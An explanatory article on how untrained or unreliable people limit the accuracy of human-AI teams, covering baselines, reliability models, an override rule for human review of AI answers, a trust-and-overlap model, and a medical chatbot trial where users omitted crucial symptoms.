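# How an untrained or unreliable human limits a human-AI team

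## What a human-AI team is and how its reliability is measured

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that together produce one answer, decision or action. The team can get the answer wrong even when the AI has the necessary knowledge and the person has the necessary information. For example, a person with a sudden, severe headache asks a chatbot what to do. They mention the headache but not how suddenly it came on, and ask whether stress could be the cause. The chatbot advises rest. It would have named a possible bleed around the brain and advised calling an ambulance if the person had described the symptoms fully.

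Losses of this kind can be large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from Oxford in which large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole written case. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

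Human-AI teams include more than people working with chatbots. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a detection program is part of one, and so is an office worker who approves each message before an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers) sends it. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define human-AI teaming as people and AI agents working interdependently toward shared objectives. They add that the word "team" does not imply anything human-like about the machine.

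### Three baselines

Judging a team requires three measurements on the same task: how often the person is right without the AI, how often the AI is right when it receives the whole task directly (the AI-alone baseline), and how often the final answer or action is right after the two have worked together (team accuracy).

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 75%. The team is 15 points more accurate than the person alone but 15 points less accurate than the AI alone, so on accuracy it would have been better to leave the person out. A report that compared the team only with the person would omit that loss. Researchers call it complementarity, or sometimes synergy, when a team outperforms both of its members. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property relative to a particular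 task and dataset, so a team could have it on one set of X-rays but not on another.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies with all three numbers. Clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw an AI's output, then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team |
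| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding potential, colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

All seven teams beat the clinician alone. Only three also beat the AI, and in those three the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the X-rays.

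Seven studies are a small sample, but a much larger body of evidence agrees with them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, teams performed 0.53 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the human or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Without that baseline, an experiment cannot show whether the person added anything. Teams also gained most over humans alone when the AI alone outperformed the human alone, so a large gain may mostly reflect a good AI.

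The exact effect sizes deserve less weight than their signs, because results varied a great deal between experiments and AI agents screened studies and extracted data with only small human audits. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older, non-generative systems, found the same two signs.

Some human-AI teams are exceptions to the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements. The "human-only" participants still worked from the output of a conventional ordering algorithm, just as the control group in the medical trial could search the web. The human baseline in an experiment is usually a person with whatever tools they would otherwise have used.

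### Accuracy on average and reliability

All of these figures are averages, which are a poor guide to what the next user will get. Engineers define reliability more strictly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines it for AI as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. Those conditions include the intended users, so an AI that has proved reliable when cardiologists use it still has to be tested with their patients before it can be considered reliable for them.

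*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits the reliability of AI agents into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result each time the agent repeats a task. Robustness means a rephrased request or a minor technical fault does not spoil the result. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety means failures do limited harm.

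Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking *p*, the success rate over repeated runs of one task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two AIs with the same accuracy can score differently. If one succeeds nine times in ten on every task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 0.64 for consistency and the second scores 1. The second is easier to work with because a user can learn which task not to give it. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

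In a human-AI team, the user is another source of variation. Bean and colleagues found two participants who had sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. An accuracy score gives the second answer the same weight as wrongly sending somebody with a cold to the doctor. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score.

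### Three ways of being untrained

A user can lack subject knowledge, skill in using AI, or a sense of when they or the AI are likely to be wrong, and a user who has one of these may lack another. A doctor who has never used a chatbot knows which symptoms matter, but may not know that a chatbot will often answer a vague question without asking for the missing facts. A layperson who uses chatbots every day may write clear requests and ask good follow-up questions, but still be unable to tell whether a plausible diagnosis is correct.

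Either of them may also be bad at recognizing errors. The doctor may put too much faith in a first impression, and the layperson may trust a chatbot about chest pain because it was right about recipes. Psychologists call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity, and measure it by checking whether a person is more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues treat it as a separate competence that covers both monitoring one's own confidence and judging the reliability of an outside source. A person without it drifts into overreliance (accepting AI output that is wrong) or underreliance (rejecting AI output that is right), and may well do both on different questions.

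Subject experts do not automatically have this sense. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both conditions. People without expertise do not entirely lack the sense, either. One lay participant in the medical trial seems to have deliberately withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested.

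### Series and parallel

Reliability engineers have two basic models of how components combine into a system, and both fit people working with AI. One is the series system, which the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a system that fails as soon as any component fails. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities.

Suppose a user describes a problem adequately with probability 0.90. Given an adequate description, the AI answers correctly with probability 0.80, and given a correct answer, the user understands and follows it with probability 0.95. All three steps succeed with probability 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, which is lower than the probability of any single step. The steps need not be independent for this multiplication to hold, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Even if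 the AI always answered correctly given an adequate description, the user's two steps would limit the team's probability of success to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

A parallel system fails only when every component fails, so its probability of failure is found by multiplying the components' probabilities of failure. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that safety tests should treat AI this way, as an extra check on a fallible person. If a laboratory researcher spots 80% of hazards, an AI spots 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of cases, so the team catches 94%. If the researcher is exhausted on a night shift and spots only half of the hazards, the team with the same AI catches 85%. On this view, an AI that falls short of a benchmark's pass mark could still make a laboratory much safer.

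The arithmetic is correct, but Radpour acknowledges that it holds only if the errors are largely unrelated and the person acts on the AI's warnings. If the AI also misses every hazard the researcher misses, the pair catches 80%, no more than the researcher caught alone. Radpour calls correlated errors like these the most dangerous regime. If the researcher stops looking and relies on the AI, the pair catches 70%, and the laboratory is less safe than it was without the AI. Pan and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems of several AI agents, where agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so simple multiplication gives the wrong answer.

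Hazard-spotting is an unusually easy case because a warning from either partner is enough. Most questions need a single answer, so someone has to choose when the person and the AI disagree. A human-AI team may then be closer to what NIST calls a standby system, in which a switch brings in a backup when the main unit fails. In NIST's example, a space probe with one computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission, and adding a standby computer raises the chance to 81%. The calculation assumes that the switch works, but when a person supervises an AI, the person is both the switch and the backup.

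For a team to count as parallel, the person must have grounds for judgment that do not come from the AI, or they will repeat its errors. They must notice when the AI is wrong and replace its answer with a correct one. They must also leave its correct answers alone and accept its correction when they are wrong. Campagner and colleagues proved that, if the AI is more accurate than the person and the two never abandon an answer they agree on, the team is more accurate than the AI alone only when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

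Noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities, and people can fail at either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. When the model's suggestion was wrong, participants given one form of AI assistance adopted it 61% of the time. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they reached the right answer in only 28.9% of cases. The questions were hard by design, but those are the ones on which a team most needs a backup.

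Real work often mixes the two arrangements. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents the procedure as current, and a technician who accepts it. No single component appears to have failed, but the resulting action is wrong. A technician who knew the current procedure could have prevented this, but without that knowledge the technician was only another component in series.

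### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a person will fail at a given task under given conditions. One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts from a default error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a situation and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, procedures and training. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007), the 1995 version multiplies the error rate by 10 for low experience combined with poor training, so that diagnosis fails one time in ten, and halves it for high experience with good training. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a more detailed method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*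 (2022). It divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and adjusts the estimate for 20 influences, including training. NRC staff have been exploring a move from SPAR-H to this method. SPAR-H's tenfold multiplier is rough because the developers used expert judgment to match the method's categories to an older handbook, and Boring and Blackman caution that the factors may not multiply, or act independently of one another, in real work. The figures also describe reactor crews, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a person asking a chatbot about a headache.

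## How a less accurate human lowers the accuracy of a strong AI

If an AI is rarely wrong, a person who reviews its answers has few errors to fix and many correct answers that they could mistakenly change. A careful and fairly competent reviewer can therefore make a strong AI's answers less accurate overall, even if no single decision looks foolish.

### The override rule

Three numbers settle whether the person helps. One is the AI-alone accuracy, *a*. Another is the correction rate, *c*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person puts right. The last is the false-override rate, *h*, the share of the AI's right answers that the person replaces with a wrong one. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person leaves 1 − *h* of those answers standing. The AI is wrong in the other 1 − *a*, and the person rescues a fraction *c* of them. So

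team accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*, which is the answers gained minus the answers lost. The team beats the AI only when that difference is positive, and rearranging gives the override rule:

*c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The ratio *c*/*h* measures how selective the person is, meaning how many times more likely they are to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. The ratio *a*/(1 − *a*) is the odds that the AI is right.

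An AI that is 95% accurate gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and 50 wrong. If a human reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the right answers, the team gains 20 right answers and loses 95, finishing with 875 instead of 950. This reviewer has some ability and is four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. But the AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so that ratio would have to exceed 19 for the review to improve accuracy.

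| AI alone | Selectivity needed (*c*/*h*) | Break-even false-override rate, if the person corrects 40% of errors | Break-even false-override rate, if the person corrects every error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

In the last column, the strictest case, a person who corrects every error made by a 99% accurate AI still lowers accuracy overall if they also change more than about one in a hundred of its right answers to wrong ones.

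An error counts towards *c* only if the person both notices it and corrects it. If they notice half of the AI's errors and correct half of those, their correction rate is 25%.

If the AI improves from 95% to 99% and the reviewer behaves the same way, the team gets 895 of the 1,000 cases right, 20 more than before. The AI alone would get 990, so the gap has widened from 75 cases to 95. However good the AI becomes, this team cannot get past 90%, because the reviewer changes one in ten of the AI's right answers to a wrong one.

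A real reviewer might learn to leave a better AI's answers alone, or might find its remaining errors harder to spot. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) directly checks what happens, using the public ChatBench records of online workers answering multiple-choice questions. The experimenters had randomly given each worker one of two AI models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers answered alone, then saw the AI's response, then gave a final answer.

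With GPT-4o, workers ended up right in 51 cases where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 89 where it was right. With Llama the counts were 74 and 66. Turned into rates, the workers' behaviour was almost the same in both groups:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Correction rate | 38% | 33% |
| False-override rate | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Selectivity achieved | 4.4 | 4.1 |
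| Selectivity needed | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |

Workers were about four times as likely to fix an error as to cause one with either AI. With Llama, that was just enough for the team to match the AI alone (the difference between them was well within chance). With GPT-4o, it wasn't enough, and the team scored about three points lower than the AI alone. After accounting for who was right in each case, Kong and colleagues found no statistical sign that workers treated the two AIs differently. By contrast, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o outperformed it.

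The same calculation applies to experts. Campagner and colleagues analysed clinical studies that included one on knee scans and one on ulcerative colitis. In both, the AI was about 80% accurate, so the clinicians needed a selectivity of about 4 to match it. The radiologists reading knee scans made 203 corrections and 249 false overrides, a selectivity of 3.3, and the team did worse than the AI. The clinicians rating colitis made 546 corrections and 360 false overrides, a selectivity of 6, and the team did better than the AI.

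Clinicians in the losing studies resisted the AI's mistakes well enough, but they also resisted its good advice, which was far more common. In the 284 knee cases where the radiologist's own diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the radiologist switched in only 46. In the 223 cases where the radiologist was right and the AI wrong, radiologists kept their own diagnosis in 202. The other three losing studies show the same pattern. These counts poorly fit Campagner and colleagues' description of the losing studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's corrective role.

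The study design may have encouraged this. In all seven clinical studies, as in the ChatBench records, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's, which gave them a reason to defend their own.

### Weighing the AI's evidence

The override rule gives the result of a person's choices but does not explain how they make them. Kong and colleagues model this for questions with two possible answers that are equally likely at first. The person and the AI each hold a number of cues, or pieces of evidence about the answer. For a mechanics problem, these might be the relevant physical principles, a telling feature of one of the options, or a memory of similar problems. Each partner adds up their cues into odds in favour of one answer. The person then combines the two sets of odds, and may give the AI's less weight than their own. Kong and colleagues call the weight given to the AI's odds trust.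 A trust of 1 means taking those odds at face value, and 0 means ignoring them.

Suppose a person is 80% sure of an answer (odds of 4 to 1) and the AI is 95% sure of the opposite (odds of 19 to 1). If their evidence is independent, dividing the AI's odds by the person's gives odds of 19 to 4 in favor of the AI's answer, so the person should switch.

Kong and colleagues estimated an actual trust of 0.285 from the ChatBench records. Trust works as an exponent on the odds, so the AI's odds of 19 to 1 shrink to 19^0.285, or about 2.3 to 1. The person's own odds of 4 to 1 are now higher, so they keep their answer. The AI's confidence would have to exceed 99% to change this person's mind.

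Over many cases, the effect on accuracy depends on how much evidence each partner usually has. Kong and colleagues call this capability, written τ, and someone with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who is 80% accurate has a capability of 1.42, and an AI that is 95% accurate has 5.41. When the two share no evidence and the person's trust is β, the formula for the team is

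team accuracy = Φ[(τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A))]

With β = 1, the value in the square brackets is 1.85 and the team is about 97% accurate. With β = 0.285, the value is 1.54 and the team is about 94% accurate. So a person who is right 80% of the time and has wholly independent evidence could make the team nearly two points more accurate than a 95% accurate AI alone, but by giving the AI too little weight, they make the team about one point less accurate than the AI.

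The same formula gives the following results for an 80% accurate person working with weaker and stronger AIs, again with no shared evidence.

| AI alone | Team, trust 0.285 | Team, ideal weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 82.1% | 83.9% |
| 80% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

At a trust of 0.285, the team is more accurate than either partner alone until the AI reaches about 90% accuracy, after which the AI does better alone. The potential gain from adding the person also shrinks as the AI improves. With an AI that is 99% accurate, even ideal weighting adds only 0.3 points, and the person can easily lower the team's accuracy by more than that.

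Kong and colleagues estimated trust from 2,199 answers by 315 workers. They compared how closely the final answers followed each worker's stated confidence with how closely those answers followed the AI's accuracy on the same question, measured over up to 50 repeated attempts. The estimate is far below 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.246 to 0.322, and it stayed between 0.22 and 0.37 under other ways of handling questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong.

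Some of this shortfall may have arisen because workers couldn't reliably tell which questions the AI was good at, rather than because they distrusted it. They saw only one response to each question, not the AI's record over 50 attempts, and that response might sound equally sure on an easy question and a hopeless one. The model assumes that the AI's message conveys exactly how strong its evidence is, so any failure to convey this appears as distrust.

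Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that settled disagreements between worker and AI by picking the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. This raised team accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers had read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and could presumably see that some of it was bad. Telling everyone to trust AI more would therefore have raised accuracy with GPT-4o but lowered it with Llama.

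### When the person and the AI know the same things

The person and the AI often share some of their evidence, although the discussion so far has treated it as separate. A student and an AI may rely on the same textbook derivation, or a doctor and an AI on the same line in a patient's notes. Kong and colleagues define overlap, written λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

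When a person and an AI have seen some of the same evidence, the person can go wrong by counting it twice. For example, a doctor may have five equally strong findings, two pointing to infection and three pointing away from it. The AI has seen only the two that point to infection, so when it suggests infection, it tells the doctor nothing new. If the doctor takes this for an independent second opinion, those two findings count twice and outweigh the other three, and the doctor switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

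If a person ignores overlap entirely, the β² in the formula for team accuracy becomes β(β + 2λ). Overlap appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always makes the team less accurate.

A more capable AI can therefore make the team less accurate. Suppose the 80% accurate person fully trusts an AI whose evidence is 90% shared with theirs. If the AI is no better than a coin toss, it has no evidence to add, and the team is 80% accurate. As the AI's accuracy rises to about 67%, the team's accuracy falls to 79%, because the AI gives the person more evidence to double-count and little that is new. Beyond that point, the benefit of the new evidence grows faster than the harm from double-counting. The team returns to 80% when the AI reaches about 77%, and keeps improving as the AI does.

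In the model, improving the AI reduces team accuracy only when overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust in the AI. That threshold is 50% for a fully trusting person and about 86% for someone with a trust of 0.285. Low trust protects against double-counting because the person gives the duplicated evidence little weight. The AI must also be much weaker than the person throughout the range in which accuracy falls, and the loss in the example is only one point. When the AI is the stronger partner, improving it further never reduces team accuracy in the model.

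When the AI is strong, overlap between its evidence and the person's lowers team accuracy by leaving the person with less to add. An AI that is 95% accurate has nearly four times the capability of a person who is 80% accurate. It could have every cue the person has, and those cues would still make up only 26% of its evidence. The person's opinion should then get zero weight, and the best possible team accuracy would be the AI's own 95%. If the person trusts the AI fully but treats their own opinion as independent evidence, team accuracy falls to 94%. With a trust of 0.285, it falls to 90%. Such complete overlap may be common for people without subject knowledge, because the few relevant facts they have are usually ones the AI has too. They may still know something the AI does not, such as how the pain started, but that can help only if they can tell that it matters.

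In this model, the person alone, the AI alone or the team can be most accurate. The person does best alone if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows. The AI does best alone if it is strong enough, and such a level of strength always exists if the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's at all and the person ignores that overlap. The team does best between these two cases, in a range that shrinks as the overlap grows. If our 80% accurate person fully trusts an AI that shares half its evidence with them, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the team once its own accuracy passes about 86%.

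In this model, a person who judged the overlap correctly and gave the AI its proper weight would never do worse than either partner alone, because they could always give one side a weight of zero. Every loss in the model therefore comes from how people combine evidence.

The overlap in the ChatBench records seems to have been low. Kong and colleagues' preferred method put it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Another of their methods gave 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, which reverses the order of the two AIs, so the exact figures are very uncertain. How far workers allowed for the overlap is even less certain, because one method suggested they allowed for about a third of it and the other suggested they allowed for all of it.

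### Overconfidence

The model rests on the optimistic assumption that people interpret their own evidence correctly, so that someone who feels 80% sure is right 80% of the time. A novice who lacks both subject knowledge and a sense of their own errors may feel far surer than their accuracy justifies.

The formula also covers such a person, because the decision depends only on the relative weight of the two sets of evidence. Suppose the person squares their own odds, so that they treat evidence worth 4 to 1 as if it were worth 16 to 1, and feel 94% sure. This has the same effect on their choices as halving their trust in the AI. In the earlier case with no overlap, an effective trust of 0.1425 lowers the team's accuracy from about 94% to about 89%, even though the person still gets four answers in five right alone. The team is now more than five points less accurate than the AI, which is right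 95% of the time, up from a gap of about one point.

An overconfident person can also harm the team without distrusting the AI. They might sincerely say they trust it, yet override it whenever they feel sure of their own answer.

The ChatBench workers' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. In the sample that Kong and colleagues used, workers who called themselves "very confident" in their unaided answer were right 79% of the time. Those who were "somewhat confident" were right 57% of the time, and those who were "not confident" 29%, a little above guessing among four options. But very confident workers were still wrong about one time in five, while GPT-4o was wrong about one time in nine.

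### Why following the more confident partner can fail

Combining a person's and an AI's probabilities according to confidence can make the team less accurate than the AI alone, even when both give honest probabilities and neither is overconfident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is true of any such rule, including following whichever partner is surer or averaging the two.

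The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and two or more calibrated partners. A partner is calibrated if, for example, the answer is "yes" in exactly 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes". A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate partner in every possible setting, which is a very weak requirement. They call a strategy non-collaborative if it always follows the same partner, except possibly when another partner is completely certain. It may also break that partner's 50–50 ties in a fixed way. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any rule that combines the partners' judgments beyond these exceptions will therefore be less accurate than every partner in some settings.

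Following whichever partner is more confident can make a team less accurate than its AI alone, even when both partners are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether a disease is present in 20 scans. For each of the first ten, the doctor gives an 80% chance of disease, and eight of the patients have it. The AI is certain about seven of those eight. It gives a one-in-three chance for each of the other three of these ten scans, and one of those three patients has the disease. On those three scans, the doctor says yes with 80% confidence and the AI says no with 67% confidence. The team therefore follows the doctor and gets two wrong, while the AI alone would have got one wrong.

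In this example, the partners swap roles for the other ten scans. The AI estimates 80% for every scan, and the doctor has the finer judgment. The rule again gets two scans wrong. Over all 20 scans, the rule makes four errors, while the doctor and the AI each make three. Averaging their probabilities produces the same four errors.

The rule fails because calibration describes a partner's record over all the cases in which they give a certain probability, not just those in which the other partner disagrees. When the doctor gave a probability of 80%, they were right 80% of the time overall, but only a third of the time when the AI disagreed. Peng and colleagues' proof generalizes this to any rule that sometimes contradicts each partner. For each partner, they construct a set of cases in which contradicting that partner is a mistake and the rule does no better than any of the others. When these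 sets are combined, the rule is less accurate than every partner.

The theorem shows that bad settings exist for every rule, but not how common they are. It also assumes that nobody knows how the partners' errors relate to each other. A team could do better if it had records of which partner tends to be right when they disagree, or if it knew that their errors were independent. The theorem doesn't apply to the ideal user in Kong and colleagues' model because the model assumes this user knows exactly how the errors overlap.

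The one exception in the theorem suggests a division of labour in which one partner makes the decision and the other steps in only when certain, to fix obvious mistakes. This is safe because a calibrated partner who gives a probability of 100% is never wrong. Very high confidence is not enough, because a partner who is calibrated at 95% could still be wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree. An untrained user may also feel certain when they are wrong, and then the exception does not apply.

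### What experiments found on average

Arithmetic and models show that a weaker human can lower a strong AI's accuracy. For some time the best evidence on how often this happens was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of older systems. It drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

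The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for studies with few participants. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.5 means the team scored 5 points lower than whatever it was compared with.

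On average, the teams performed worse than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Teams fell short of the AI when it was the better partner (*g* = −0.54), but outperformed both partners when the human was better (*g* = +0.46). Teams still outperformed the human alone on average (*g* = +0.64).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an explanation. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to listen to it. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used one design, one pool of participants and one level of AI accuracy for different tasks:

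| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Comparing the bird and hotel-review tasks is more useful than comparing the overall averages, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Under the override rule, any reviewer can improve on a weak AI more easily than on a strong one, which could explain part of the contrast between +0.46 and −0.54. People needed a selectivity of 2.7 in both tasks, but they achieved it only with the birds. There the team gained 17 points on an AI that had been wrong in 27% of cases, so people corrected at least 63% of its errors. With the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance, their false overrides outnumbered their corrections by 4 in every 100 cases. These results fit the explanation that Vaccaro and colleagues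 offer as a hypothesis, but two tasks cannot establish it.

Performance also depended on the kind of task. On decisions among fixed options, teams did worse than their better member, with an average *g* of −0.27. The average was +0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as writing, but this came from only 34 comparisons and could be chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference to whether the team beat its better member.

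Publication bias is unlikely to have produced the overall loss, since journals would presumably have preferred reports of success. The wide variation in results is a better reason for caution. An estimated 97.7% of it reflected real differences between results rather than sampling noise (the *I*² statistic). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments used fairly simple classifiers from before the current generation of language models, so the averages may not apply to newer systems. Results may also have improved over time, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

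Later evidence has not supported that hint. In *AutoAnalysis*, which used an almost entirely new set of experiments, the average loss relative to the team's stronger member was 0.35, and it was still 0.20 after Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outliers from the 54 experiments. Teams did better relative to their stronger member when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments being compared also differed in other ways.

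Meta-analyses of language models in medicine provide less evidence on this question. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* covers 15 studies with 498 physicians, who diagnosed more accurately with a language model than without one (*g* = 0.20). That comparison does not show whether the physicians helped the models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies. In those with an AI-only arm, clinicians working with the AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone. Only two of the ten studies could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with anything from a twelvefold reduction to a thirtyfold improvement over clinicians working alone.

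## What untrained users leave out when they ask

The override rule treats the AI's accuracy as fixed and is used to calculate how much the person adds or takes away. That works for an AI that analyzes a scan directly, but a chatbot has only what the user types to go on, so the user can lower its accuracy before it answers.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent ChatGPT a message that somebody who feels ill might type, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient they had in mind has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which points to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. The message left out all of these facts. ChatGPT's reply, in July 2026, recommended rest, small sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and bananas, then listed warning signs.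 Only at the end did it ask four questions, one of which touched on major medical conditions. A patient who closed the chat after reading the advice would never have mentioned the diabetes, the skipped injection or the strange breathing.

The advice would suit most people who send that message. Suppose one in 200 of them has ketoacidosis and the rest have a stomach bug. A chatbot that assumes a stomach bug is right 199 times and dangerously wrong once. No amount of medical knowledge will let it identify that one patient without another fact, which the patient has but does not realize is important.

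Doctors learn which facts matter and ask patients for them. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Test questions for medical AI usually supply facts that someone has already selected and gathered, so a high score shows how well a model handles a prepared case. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a usable description of the problem.

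### The Oxford trial

The trial by Bean and colleagues is still the best measurement of this gap's effect. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Every scenario included irrelevant details so that participants had to pick out the relevant ones. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key.

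Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

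Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the answer key. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times, with the same two questions.

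| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while talking to a participant | Participant's final answer names one | Model alone picks the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone, which averaged 94.9%. They also did worse than the control group, who named one in 47% of cases according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The control group was more likely, too, to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

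The search engine beat a chatbot that could produce the right answer. One possible reason, which the trial did not test, is that a web page about headaches lists the danger signs whether or not the reader has thought of them, while a chatbot tends to respond to the facts it receives. Readers can check the list against their own symptoms and notice a fact they had overlooked.

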